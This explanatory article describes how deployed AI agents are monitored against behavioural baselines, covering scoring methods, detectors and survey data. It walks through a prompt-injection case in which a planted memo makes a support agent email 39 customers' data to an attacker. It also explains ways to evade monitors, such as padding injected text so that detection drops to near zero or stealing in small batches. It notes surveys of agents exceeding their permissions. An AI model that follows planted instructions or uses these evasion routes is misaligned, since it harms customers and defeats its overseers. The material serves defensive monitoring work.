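# Anomaly detection against behavioural baselines for deployed AI agents: false alarms, denial of service and graded responses

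## What a behavioural baseline is and why AI agents are monitored with one

Anomaly detection against a behavioural baseline is a way to monitor deployed AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail account, a database, a browser or a command line. The agent's operator records what it ordinarily does and condenses the records into a description of its normal behaviour, called the baseline. Monitoring software compares new activity with the baseline and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. The method comes from computer security, where researchers have applied it to people and programs since the 1980s. Its main advantage is that operators do not need to know in advance what an attack will look like.

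AI agents have already acted in ways that many of their operators did not intend. Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) takes its figure from a survey by the analyst firm EMA. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) found that 53% of organisations had had agents exceed their permissions, and 47% of respondents had had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Zenity, which sells an AI security platform, commissioned the second study.

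### A support agent in two sessions

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support agent with four tools: `read_ticket` fetches a customer's message, `look_up_order` returns an order record, `issue_refund` pays money back, and `send_email` sends a reply. A tool call is one request to a tool, including the tool's name, the arguments and the response. A session consists of the calls and outputs of one run, and a trace is the record of a session.

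In a normal session, a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the ticket and looks up the order, which shows a $40 kettle delivered two days earlier. It refunds $40 and emails an apology. The trace records four calls, all involving one customer's data.

Now suppose an attacker places a small order and types a fake memo from the shop's IT department into the delivery-note field. The memo asks for recent orders to be copied to an outside address for an audit. The attacker then opens a ticket about a late parcel. When the agent looks up the order to answer the ticket, it receives the memo along with the rest of the record. A language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may treat the memo as a command. Here the agent follows the memo, looks up 39 other customers' orders and emails their names and addresses to the attacker. Security researchers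 call this technique prompt injection, and an agent redirected this way is a hijacked agent.

A very crude baseline would catch the theft. Suppose that in several thousand past sessions the agent almost always opened only one customer's records, and never more than four customers' records. The shop could use the number of customers beyond the first as its anomaly score, which measures how far a session departs from the baseline. The kettle session scores 0 and the hijacked one scores 39. If the shop sets its threshold, the score that triggers an alarm, at 5, the monitor flags only the hijacked session.

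The same monitor can easily make both kinds of error. Suppose an office manager asks the agent about twelve orders that colleagues placed under their own names. The session scores 11 and sets off an alarm although nothing is wrong, which is a false positive. If a patient attacker has the agent copy three strangers' orders per session, each session scores 3 and sets off no alarm, which is a false negative. Lowering the threshold to 3 would catch this attacker but flag more office managers, while raising it to 12 would avoid the false alarm but let larger thefts through. Since attacks are rare in most services, even a low rate of false positives can leave the shop with more false alarms than true ones.

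### Permission rules and content filters

Shops usually have other defences too, such as permission rules. These set in advance which tools an agent may call, for example, or how large a refund it may pay. Every call in the hijacked session complies with such rules, because looking up orders and sending email are the agent's job. A rule of one customer per session would have stopped the theft, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand, and it would block the office manager every time. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) argue in *TraceAegis* that comprehensive rules take extensive manual work and still leave gaps for attacks, so they built a detector that learns from past traces. Rules do have the advantage of being predictable, since an operator can always tell which one blocked a call.

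A content filter instead classifies text, looking for injected commands, abusive language or leaked secrets. It might flag the delivery note as an attack before the agent has done anything, but it might equally pass an attack worded as a polite memo about an audit. The baseline monitor detects the 39 lookups that follow the note, without having to classify the note itself. It misses hijacks that stay within the agent's usual behaviour. If the note had only persuaded the agent to refund $40 to someone with no claim, the trace would look much like the kettle session, and the score would be 0.

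### Origins in intrusion detection

Dorothy Denning set out the general idea in her 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. She hypothesised that an intruder would use a computer system abnormally, so the system's activity records should reveal the intruder. Someone with a stolen password might log in at an odd hour or from an unfamiliar place, and read files that the account's owner never opens. The research institute SRI later built a system along these lines, called NIDES, which learned what was normal for each user, group and remote machine and flagged significant departures as potential intrusions.

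Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, built a baseline for programs rather than people. A running program uses system calls to obtain services from the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. The researchers recorded these calls while a program did ordinary work. They then slid a short window along the record and listed which calls followed each call one place later, two places later and so on. This list of pairs was the baseline. To test a new run, they slid the same window along it and counted the pairs missing from the list.

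The score was the share of pairs that failed. A run of *L* calls with a look-ahead of *k* places has *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) pairs to check. In the worked example, changing one call in a run of eight, with a look-ahead of three, makes 4 of the 18 pairs fail, for a score of 22%.

Most of their experiments concerned sendmail, the standard Unix mail program. They wrote 112 test messages to exercise its normal functions, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. Despite that volume, the baseline came to only about 1,500 pairs, and almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Other programs looked very different: checked against sendmail's baseline with a window of six, they failed on roughly 5 to 32% of pairs. The researchers then traced attacks, failed attacks and one ordinary fault. With a window of eleven, the scores were these:

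| Event | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Script that makes sendmail append text to a protected file | Successful attack | 5.2% |
| Buffer overflow through the system log, four runs | Successful attack | 1.7% to 5.3% |
| Overwriting a file through the printing program | Successful attack | 2.2% |
| Planting a file through an old mail alias | Successful attack | 0.3% |
| Two remote attack scripts on a patched system | Failed attack | 0.6% and 2.7% |
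| Two accounts forwarding mail to each other in a loop | Fault without malice | 2.3% |

The forwarding loop scored higher than the alias attack and the weakest run of the log attack, so any threshold low enough to catch those two attacks would also flag the loop. Forrest and colleagues wanted to detect such faults, though ideally at lower scores than intrusions. They set no threshold, and because they wrote the test messages themselves, their results give no false positive rate for a working mail server. They also expected the method to miss an intruder who used another person's account, since the programs would then behave as usual. The hijacked support agent presents a similar difficulty because it acts under its own valid credentials throughout.

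Commercial security products later began profiling people and devices, a practice called user and entity behaviour analytics. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* (2026), Findlay Whitelaw of the vendor Exabeam described how the software learns which systems an employee opens, when they log in and how much data they use. A significant departure from this pattern can prompt an investigation. Exabeam now sells a version for AI agents, and its product chief calls the company the first to do so, according to BetaNews' *Exabeam delivers greater insight into behavior of AI agents*.

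### Why agents are harder to profile

The Unix experiments worked because sendmail's code does not change from one message to the next. Forrest and colleagues expected the method to carry over to other programs because system calls sit at fixed places in the code, which keeps their local order consistent. A language model's next call instead depends on all the text it has processed so far, and the model usually produces text by weighted random sampling, so the same ticket can lead to different traces on different days.

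Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that directs patients to clinic departments. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, the agent may correctly call the orthopaedics and psychiatry tools in either order, so a baseline that allowed only one order would raise false alarms. But the baseline can't ignore order altogether, because it would then miss an agent that picked a department before analysing the symptoms.

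An agent's tasks also vary more. Sendmail moves mail, whereas the shop's agent may handle a cracked kettle, a customs query and a complaint in Portuguese within the same minute. Habits that help identify people are of little use for monitoring agents. TechRadar's contributor points out that activity at 3 a.m. may be suspicious in an employee but is normal for an agent, which may also contact dozens of services within seconds as part of one job. Exabeam uses this argument to sell a product, but the argument holds for any agent that works around the clock. Monitoring therefore has to compare each agent with its own past behaviour.

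The largest difference is that much of an agent's behaviour consists of language. The Unix baseline recorded only the names and order of system calls and ignored their arguments. When the support agent emails the customer or the thief, the call has the same name, and only the address and text differ. Liu and colleagues therefore count a trace as normal only if its order of calls matches patterns in earlier traces and its content makes sense for the task. In their clinic example, an agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails the content requirement, even if it has made the same calls in the same order many times before.

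### What a deviation can mean

Suppose the shop's monitor reports a session with a score of 39. The cause may be the hijack described above. It may also be a malfunction in which the order database keeps returning the wrong record and the agent tries neighbouring order numbers. The model could be misbehaving with no outsider involved, for instance by searching other customers' orders for a discount code that would let it close a difficult ticket. Or the work may be legitimate but new, such as writing to all 40 buyers of a faulty kettle that a manager has just recalled.

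All four sessions get the same score because the score measures how far behaviour has moved from the baseline, not why it moved. Liu and colleagues distinguish tool responses crafted by an attacker from those that are merely wrong, as when a triage tool matches a cough to psychiatry. Either kind can push an agent off its usual path. To find the cause, an investigator needs information beyond the score. Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, says a security team may have to know what someone asked the agent to do, whose permissions it used, and how the action fitted the assignment.

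The ambiguity matters most when an alarm triggers an automatic response. If the shop's software suspends the agent at every alarm, it stops the recall notices as well as the thefts, and an outsider who learns to set off alarms can shut down customer support.

### How many organisations have a working baseline

Survey figures from November 2026 suggest that many security teams do not yet have a usable baseline. The figures come from the *2026 State of Behavioral Security Report*, for which the security firm Abnormal AI questioned security professionals about their own organisations. Geller (2026), in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, reported that 46% of respondents could not establish safe baselines for agent activity. Pogorelec reported that about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective at doing so.

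These teams already have experience with baselines. More than 81% said that their organisations relied on behavioural anomaly detection to a major or extensive degree, and 76.2% kept baselines for user sign-ins. Roughly half kept them for AI agents, about the same as for service accounts and for the connections applications use to exchange data. Yet about 72% considered their organisations better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, a category that includes agents, than from people. That confidence is hard to reconcile with the lower coverage, unless respondents were thinking of scheduled backups and other predictable software. All these figures are self-assessments, and none measures how many attacks a baseline caught.

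Abnormal AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *AI Security* advertises baselines for "every user, application, and agent", and *Abnormal AI expands security suite with five products* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company added a product named AI Agent Security a month before the survey came out. The survey's finding that nearly half of security teams cannot do this for themselves is useful to a firm that offers to do it for them, as is its finding that 43% of respondents named AI agents as the area where their organisations would invest most over the next two years, more than three times the share for the next most common answer.

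Some of the difficulties respondents reported are specific enough to be credible regardless of who paid for the survey. A security chief at a software company described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. Pogorelec writes that in such a case a team may see the network traffic but still struggle to work out which agent produced it, particularly if the agent existed only for that job.

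## What is recorded about an agent and which features carry the signal

A baseline can cover only what the operator's software records. Monitoring tools usually store a session as a series of timed steps, or spans. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), each span has an identifier, a type such as "model call" or "tool call", a status, a start time, a duration and often the step's input and output. Runs in that study typically produced tens to a few hundred spans. The kettle session would produce about ten: four tool calls, five model turns (one before each call and one after the last), and one span for the whole run.

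OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open standard, gives these fields common names so that different products can read the same record. It covers the tool's name, the model, the server's address, any error, and the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model read and wrote. The log includes a tool's arguments and response, and the model's instructions, inputs and outputs, only if the operator opts in. A shop using the default log settings would therefore see that its agent had called `look_up_order` 40 times, but not whose orders it had opened or where it had sent the emails.

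Government guidance recommends collecting much more data. On 1 May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released joint guidance on AI agents with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to TechInformed, it advises operators to monitor user prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. Many operators can't collect all of that. A company that deploys another firm's agent may have no access to its prompts or reasoning, so Liu and colleagues designed TraceAegis to need only each tool's input and output and the order of calls. A gateway, the server that relays calls between agent and tools, can supply all three.

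Teams of agents complicate the record further. In *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), five cooperating agents each write their own log, so following a single request requires joining the logs.

### Signals in the tool calls

Tool names and their order are easy to log and closest to what Forrest and colleagues recorded for Unix programs. They can show an agent using a tool for the first time, or making familiar calls in an unfamiliar order. But many ordinary jobs use the same tools in the same order as data theft. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026), a detector labelled a routine report as data theft because the workflow queried a database, made a PDF and emailed it. The detector misclassified 10 of 15 legitimate workflows. The researchers blamed training data with too few normal traces, but even with more training, those three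 tool names would not show whether the PDF went to a manager or a competitor.

Some platforms also log what the agent intended to do. *BekchiAI* (2026) describes one that records the agent's planned tools, then lists unplanned calls and unused planned tools. In the hijacked support session, `send_email` would appear in neither list, since the agent planned to email the customer and did use the tool. The comparison is more useful when an attack requires a tool that the original task does not.

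Call rates and data volumes measure how much an agent does. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, suggests measuring a support agent's volume of outgoing email and number of retrievals across customers, which is close to the shop's crude score. For a coding agent, it suggests the rate of code commits and the commands executed. Rates can be useful even when the monitor has very little other data. Microsoft sells a service that builds a baseline for each agent and flags unusual numbers of sign-ins, access to unfamiliar resources and failed attempts to reach forbidden ones. All its detections run offline, so they don't stop an action in progress.

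The volume of data returned needs its own measurement because one call can return a whole table of customers. A monitor can count the rows or characters in a response without reading them. But response size is a risky signal, because an attacker who writes part of a response also controls its length. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, demonstrated this on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 sessions generated by a language model. The hijacked sessions tended to have shorter tool responses, and the detectors relied on this difference. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each injected text, the detection rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for a detector that used tool counts and other behavioural measurements, and from 68.2% to zero for one that read the sequence of calls. The researchers tested only the detectors'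 scores, so it is unknown whether the longer injections would still have hijacked an agent.

The destination of a connection can distinguish activities that otherwise look identical. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes an AI agent and an ordinary program that run the same script with the same pattern of network connections. They differ only in the remote service they contact, so a detector that ignores the service must flag both or neither. Network records would not be enough for the support agent, because all the shop's mail leaves through the same mail server and the thief's address appears only in the arguments of `send_email`.

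Timing adds information that the order of an agent's actions doesn't capture. A list of 39 lookups looks the same whether the agent made them in two seconds or over a day. Start times are easy to get because every span has one, but the intervals between them can change for harmless reasons, such as a slow database or a busy afternoon.

The arguments and responses contain the most detail but are the hardest to profile. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) contrasts agents with conventional online services, where users' actions or fixed rules determine the parameters of each call and keep them fairly stable. A language model writes an agent's arguments, so the shop's agent may never send the same email twice. A detector that compared them with a list of previously seen values would flag nearly everything. Detectors often instead use a small language model to convert each text into an embedding, a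 long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

### Signals in the outputs

Length is the easiest feature of an agent's written output to measure, because standard logs include the token count even when they omit the text. If the shop's replies suddenly become much longer, the agent may be pasting order records into them, or it may have received a new instruction to explain the returns policy in full.

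Refusal rate is the share of requests that an agent declines. A rise may mean that someone is probing the agent with forbidden requests, or that a model update has made it more cautious. A fall may mean that someone has found wording that gets around its restrictions. Counting refusals usually requires software that classifies the replies, since a refusal otherwise looks like any other completed message.

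A monitor can also record what types of data an agent discloses. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* describes a template that detects agent responses containing sensitive information or protected material. The shop could scan each email and count the home addresses in it. A delivery confirmation normally contains one address, so 39 would reveal the theft directly. The scanner has to read each email, but it can then keep only the category and the count.

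Embeddings make it possible to compare texts by meaning. The usual measure for two embeddings *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The distance between them is 1 minus their similarity. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) notes that cosine similarity picks up differences in phrasing that counts miss. The shop could average the embeddings of past replies about late parcels and measure each new reply's distance from that average.

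Some distance is normal, since a model words its answers differently each time. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) argues that telling a real change from noise requires measuring the variation between repeated runs of one prompt. An embedding also captures little about consequences. For example, the distance between an apology sent to the customer and the same apology sent to a stranger is zero, because the text is identical.

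### Costs in privacy and computation

A full log of the support agent's work contains customers' names, addresses and complaints. It in effect duplicates part of the customer database where the people who maintain the monitor can read it. OpenTelemetry suggests that operators with sensitive data store the text separately, with its own access controls, and put only a reference to it in the log.

Metadata, meaning facts about a call such as its tool, size and time, exposes less than the call's content but can still reveal private information. *ANT* (2026) tried to infer what agents were doing from encrypted network traffic, without reading the content, and its best method identified the type of task with 72.7% accuracy. An employer who logs only the traffic of employees' assistants may therefore learn a good deal about what the employees asked for.

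Computation matters less for simple counts. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, ran behavioural baselines over security logs at 473,000 events per second on one processor core, and each detector cost less than $0.0003 per million events. A language model took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds to judge a single alert, at a cost of $0.0008 to $0.009. At those prices an operator can count everything, but will probably want a language model to read only the sessions that a cheaper method has already flagged.

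### How much the text adds

Operators could avoid most of the loss of privacy if metadata were enough to catch attacks. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared metadata and content features on recorded sessions. Its main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches, and uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Eight language models produced the 605 normal sessions, while a single model, glm-4-flash, produced all 3,797 attacked sessions. The attacker altered both the inputs and the outputs of tools in about 82% of the attacked sessions, only the outputs in 11% and only the inputs in 7%.

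A second dataset, ATBench, has 502 normal and 497 attacked sessions with 2,084 different tools. Its sessions have a median of two or three calls. Zavrak also pooled the two datasets and added 832 normal sessions from a third source.

The detector represented each session as a graph with one node per tool call. One kind of edge joined each call to the next. Another joined two calls when data seemed to flow between them, meaning that the later call's arguments contained the start of the earlier call's response or one of the first few longer words in it. In the hijacked support session, such an edge could connect a lookup that returned a customer's name to the email that passed the name on.

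Each node carried one of two sets of features. The metadata set contained the tool's name, the response's length and a hash of the arguments. The hash is a number that helps show whether two calls had the same arguments without revealing them. The content set contained embeddings of the arguments and the response, computed from the first 512 characters of each. Zavrak then trained classifiers to separate normal from attacked sessions and measured their AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random attacked session above a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

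| Features | Classifier | AUROC on RAS-Eval | AUROC on ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Graph neural network | 0.640 | not tested |
| Content | Neural network without the graph | 0.896 | not tested |
| Content | Graph neural network | 0.917 | 0.762 |
| Content | Logistic regression | 0.917 | 0.743 |
| Content | Tree ensemble (random forest) | 0.974 | 0.784 |
| Content | Tree ensemble (XGBoost) | 0.975 | 0.758 |

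Content made by far the largest difference on RAS-Eval. The graph contributed little, since logistic regression, a simple classifier, matched the graph network without using it. Tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, did best. The XGBoost version detected 92.7% of the attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of the normal ones. The same method was much weaker on ATBench, which Zavrak attributes to shorter sessions and subtler attacks.

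Reading the text also helped little against one kind of attack. The graph network's recall, the share of attacked sessions it found, was 0.368 when the attacker had altered only a tool's inputs, compared with 0.818 for altered outputs and 0.869 when both had changed. Replacing one file path or account number barely changes the embedding of the arguments, though it may completely change the result. The shop would face this problem if a hijacked agent refunded the right amount to the wrong account. The 0.368 figure comes from 57 sessions in one training run, so it could easily shift.

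Metadata looks more useful than it is when the training and test sets share tasks. When Zavrak divided the sessions at random, so that both sets contained the same tasks, metadata scored 0.898. With only new tasks in the test set, it scored 0.640, while content fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891. Zavrak's explanation is that different tasks use different tools, so a classifier can memorise which tools go with which task instead of learning what an attack looks like. Results from Abbasi and colleagues on AgentDrift, where tasks in the same domain share their tools, fit this explanation. A classifier using only tool counts lost nothing on new tasks, scoring 0.788 compared with 0.777 on the standard test.

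The advantage of content over metadata probably depends a good deal on the type of attack. The attacks in RAS-Eval mostly replace the contents of calls without changing which tools are called, so they leave little trace in the metadata. A hijack that causes 39 extra lookups changes the metadata too. When Abbasi and colleagues compared feature types on AgentDrift, behavioural measurements that ignored tool names reached an AUROC of 0.830. Adding tool names raised this to 0.879, and a model that read the sequence of calls reached 0.936.

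Full text reached 0.999 in the same comparison, but much of that score came from how the sessions were generated. The generator used a different template for each category, so a classifier can do very well by using the date token "2026", which occurred in 74% of normal training sessions and only 5% of attacked ones.

Zavrak's results may reflect a similar shortcut. One model produced all the RAS-Eval attacks, while eight produced the normal sessions, so the text classifiers may have learned partly to recognise the attack model's style. A check showed that metadata could not identify the model, but nobody has ruled out that the embeddings can. Both datasets are also research benchmarks, and attacks on working systems may look different.

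This detector has two further limitations as a live behavioural monitor. It classifies a session only after the last call, by which time the support agent has already emailed the customer data. It also learns from labelled attacks, whereas a pure baseline method would learn from normal sessions alone. Zavrak tried training the graph network on normal sessions first and then on labelled ones, but with at least 5% of the labels available, this did no better than using the labels from the start. The study therefore shows which features help to recognise known kinds of attack, but gives only indirect evidence about a monitor trained only on normal sessions.

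### Comparing like with like

Whatever features a monitor uses, it needs a rule for choosing which past sessions to compare a new one with. Conditioning a baseline on a factor means keeping a separate description of normal behaviour for each value of that factor. The most basic factor is the agent itself, because a coding agent's normal activity would be alarming in a support agent. AWS warns that, for this reason, generic thresholds produce either false alarms or missed detections.

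The model version matters because a new model may write longer replies or use different tools. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that responded, which helps when a provider redirects requests. However, a model's behaviour can change while its version label stays the same. *The Dice Roll Method* cites research that found such changes in ChatGPT's accuracy and style.

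Task type is worth including because much of an agent's choice of tools depends on the task, as the random splits showed. The shop would compare a refund session with other refunds, not with product recalls. The label should come from a source an attacker can't easily influence. If the agent chooses it, a hijacked agent could label its session as a recall, for which opening 40 customers' records is normal. Conditioning on the customer would solve the office manager's problem, because twelve orders under different names would soon become normal for that customer.

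The hour of day can matter even for an agent that runs around the clock, because the work it receives can follow a daily schedule. The clearest evidence on which features matter comes from Canale's November 2026 study, although it covers cloud logs in general rather than AI agents. The logs came from a simulated large provider modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The simulated attackers read whole database tables or copied unusual amounts of data between sites. None of the detection systems that kept false alarms within a workable limit caught these thefts, because none had a baseline for the volume of data read or copied.

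Canale added baselines for data volume. For databases, it tracked the number of rows that each account read from each table at each hour of the day. For copying between sites, it tracked the number of bytes for each type of traffic, also by hour. With these baselines, the recommended system found 29 of the 39 thefts, and the baselines added no false alerts. A version that ignored the hour found 24 thefts and raised 10 false alerts, all on backup traffic at night, when backups between sites ran at about 30 times their daytime level.

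The backups also caused the version that ignored the hour to miss real thefts, because they made large transfers look ordinary. It caught only 2 of the 14 unusual transfers between sites, while the hourly version caught 7. Both versions caught 22 of the 25 database thefts, so the hour helped only where the normal volume varied enormously over the day. Canale also wrote these baselines after noticing that the system missed this type of theft. The result shows that a baseline for the right quantity can catch a type of theft that the system was known to miss, but it is weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has anticipated.

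Every added factor leaves fewer past sessions for each baseline. If the shop handles 4,800 tickets a month and conditions on five ticket types, 24 hours of the day and two model versions, it has 240 baselines with an average of 20 sessions each, and those for 4 a.m. may have none. When Canale's software had fewer than five past values for an account and table at a given hour, it used values from other hours for the same account and table, then the account's other tables, and finally other accounts that read the same table.

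## How normal behaviour is modelled and deviations are scored

After choosing which features to record and which past sessions to compare, an operator needs a model that turns new activity into an anomaly score. The simplest models compare one count with its average. Others learn which calls tend to follow one another and what arguments they carry, and the most computationally intensive use a language model trained to recognise faulty sessions. A more detailed model can detect subtler deviations, but it also has more reasons to flag ordinary work.

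### Rates and first-time events

A rate model counts an agent's calls in each hour and compares the latest count with the past average. NabaOS's *Anomaly Detection*, part of the documentation for a platform that runs AI agents, gives a typical rule, which raises an alert when an agent's calls in an hour exceed three times its hourly average. In the documentation's example, an agent that averages 5 calls an hour makes 18, and the ratio of 3.6 produces a medium-severity alert. Ratios from 6 to 9 are high severity. Ratios above 9 are critical, and the software halts the agent.

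The ratio does not show how unusual 18 calls are. For that, the operator needs a probability model. If calls arrive independently at a steady average of λ an hour, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of *n* or more calls is

P(X ≥ n) = Σ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, summed over k = n, n + 1, n + 2 and so on.

With λ = 5 and *n* = 18, the chance is about 0.0000054. An agent running around the clock would have such an hour about once every 21 years, so the alert looks like strong evidence that something is wrong.

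However, an agent's calls are not independent, because one task triggers several of them. Suppose the shop's support agent makes four calls per ticket, so that 5 calls an hour correspond to 1.25 tickets. It will make at least 18 calls whenever five customers write within the same hour, which happens about once in 110 hours even if customers write independently. Four tickets produce 16 calls, which is enough to trigger the rule, so the shop would get a false alarm about once a day.

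Counts are overdispersed when their variance exceeds their mean. In a Poisson distribution the two are equal. Grouping calls into tickets raises the variance to 20, and busy periods raise it further. A common model for overdispersed counts is the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is μ + μ²/*k* for a mean of μ. Calls bunch strongly when *k* is small. With *k* = 1, the chance of *n* or more calls is (μ/(μ + 1))^n.

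| Assumption, with an average of 5 calls an hour | Variance | Chance of 18 or more calls | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent calls (Poisson) | 5 | 0.00054% | Once in 21 years |
| Independent tickets with four calls each | 20 | 0.9% | Every four or five days |
| Strong bunching (negative binomial, *k* = 1) | 30 | 3.8% | About once a day |

A fixed ratio also works differently for agents that make few calls and agents that make many. An agent that averages one call every two hours triggers the rule with two calls in an hour. The shop with 4,800 tickets a month makes about 27 calls an hour, so its threshold is about 80. The hijacked session that stole 39 customers' details made 42 calls, which would bring an average hour's total to 69 and raise no alarm. The shop's count of customers per session, described earlier, would still flag the theft.

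NabaOS also keeps lists of the tools, network domains and file paths that each agent has used, and raises an alert when a new one appears. The alert's severity is low for a new tool, medium for a new domain and high for a file that holds credentials. This model needs no arithmetic and suits agents that use the same few resources every day, but a research agent that keeps visiting new websites would trigger constant alerts.

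### Call sequences

A Markov model takes the order of calls into account. From past sessions it estimates P(*b* | *a*), the probability that the agent's next call is *b* when its latest call was *a*. For a session with calls a₁ to aₙ, the score is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

S = −Σ ln P(aᵢ₊₁ | aᵢ), summed over i = 1 to n − 1.

The rarer a transition is, the more it adds to the score, and one that always happens adds nothing. Suppose the support agent went from `read_ticket` to `look_up_order` 90% of the time. After a lookup, it issued a refund 40% of the time, sent an email 50% of the time and looked up another order 10% of the time. After a refund, it sent an email 95% of the time. The kettle session then scores 0.11 + 0.92 + 0.05, or about 1.1. The hijacked session has 39 transitions from one lookup to another, each adding 2.30, and scores 90.6 in total.

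| Session | Transitions | Score | Score per transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for a cracked kettle | 3 | 1.1 | 0.36 |
| Office manager asking about twelve orders | 13 | 26.1 | 2.01 |
| Theft of 39 customers' details | 41 | 90.6 | 2.21 |

A threshold of 50 would separate the theft from the other two sessions. But the total score grows with the length of a session, so an uneventful session of about 75 calls would score as high as the office manager's. Dividing by the number of transitions removes this effect, but it gives the office manager's session and the theft almost the same score.

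Transitions that have never occurred need special treatment because the logarithm of zero is infinite. The usual solution is to add a small number, such as one, to every count. If there are four tools and the agent made 1,000 calls directly after `read_ticket`, none of them to `issue_refund`, the estimated probability of that transition is 1/1,004, which adds 6.9 to the score. Paying a refund without looking up the order would raise the agent's score no more than three repeated lookups would, leaving it far below the threshold of 50. Like the Unix baseline, the model ignores arguments.

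*ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that uses the same kind of model for prediction. It learns a Markov chain from an agent's traces and calculates the probability that the agent will reach an unsafe state. In one experiment, with an agent that carries out physical tasks, the researchers learned the chain from 30 traces per task. So few traces can easily omit rare but legitimate steps. For example, a step that the agent takes in 2% of runs will be missing from a set of 30 traces more than half the time.

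### Execution units and their conditions

A Markov model can tolerate different orders of calls, but it doesn't represent which orders are interchangeable. TraceAegis, the detector that Liu and colleagues tested on a clinic agent, is designed to learn this from normal traces. It first assigns each tool a level based on the earliest position where the tool occurs. It then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all traces, so that each trace moves down one level at a time and tools that occur in either order share a level. In the clinic, the tool that fetches symptom keywords is at the top level, the tool that recommends departments is at the second, and the departments' own tools share the third.

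TraceAegis then splits each trace into short paths through these levels, called execution units. A session that covers orthopaedics and then psychiatry becomes two units, one ending in each department, and the reverse order produces the same two. This greatly reduces the data needed, because a patient can visit five departments in 120 different orders, but all of them produce the same five units.

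A language model then writes a rule for each unit. For example, if one patient with knee pain and another with arm pain both went to orthopaedics, the model merges the two cases into a rule that accepts either symptom. When a new session arrives, TraceAegis checks whether all its units have occurred before. If they have, a language model compares the session's details with the rules. TraceAegis outputs a verdict of normal or abnormal with a reason, not a numerical score.

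Liu and colleagues tested the method on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests. For each, they created 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contained a new sequence of calls. The other half used a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a request for a supplier audit to the equipment division. The results depended heavily on which language model wrote and checked the rules:

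| Language model | Recall, clinic | Precision, clinic | Recall, purchasing | Precision, purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0% | 92.7% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 93.3% | 72.2% | 71.3% | 76.7% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are true. These figures and the published accuracy imply that the test contained about as many normal traces as abnormal ones. On that basis, the DeepSeek version raised false alarms on about 3% of the clinic's normal traces and the Gemma version on about 36%.

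The splitting step mattered most. Removing it lowered the DeepSeek version's F1 score in the clinic from 0.965 to 0.756, while removing the rules about content lowered it only to 0.908. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.

In the purchasing test, wrong content was harder to detect than wrong order. TraceAegis found all 150 new sequences with every language model, but it found only 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content when using the best model, and 64 when using Gemma. In a separate exercise at a technology company, it detected 132 of 140 sequences that attackers had altered, for example by making an agent write its report before checking its findings. The company's agent and the clinic agent both follow a fixed workflow, which suits the method. If an agent found a legitimate new route to its goal, TraceAegis would flag it because the route would produce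 a new unit.

### Automata with parameter guards

A finite-state machine, or automaton, describes behaviour as a set of states and the permitted moves between them. *Automata from Agent Traces* suggests that agents' tool use is regular enough to describe this way. The researchers built machines with only 7 to 43 states from twelve public datasets. When tested on traces not used to build them, the machines had a fitness of at least 0.997 out of 1. This suggests that normal behaviour would trigger few false alarms, but it is little evidence that the machines would detect anomalies, since a machine that permitted every move would also fit every trace.

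Praetor, which Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, presents as a firewall for agents, adds checks on arguments. It learns from traces that the operator has verified as normal:

1. It creates a state for each combination of a tool and up to three preceding tools. `send_email` after a refund is therefore a different state from `send_email` after a lookup.
2. It records every move between states, along with the arguments of the call that made the move.
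3. It turns the arguments into guards. A number must lie within the observed range, which Praetor widens by 5% of the value at each end. A category must match a value that has occurred before. For free text, Praetor averages the embeddings of past values and accepts a new text if its distance from the average is at most the largest past distance plus 0.05.
4. It deletes states with fewer than three recorded onward moves, because so few examples make unreliable guards.

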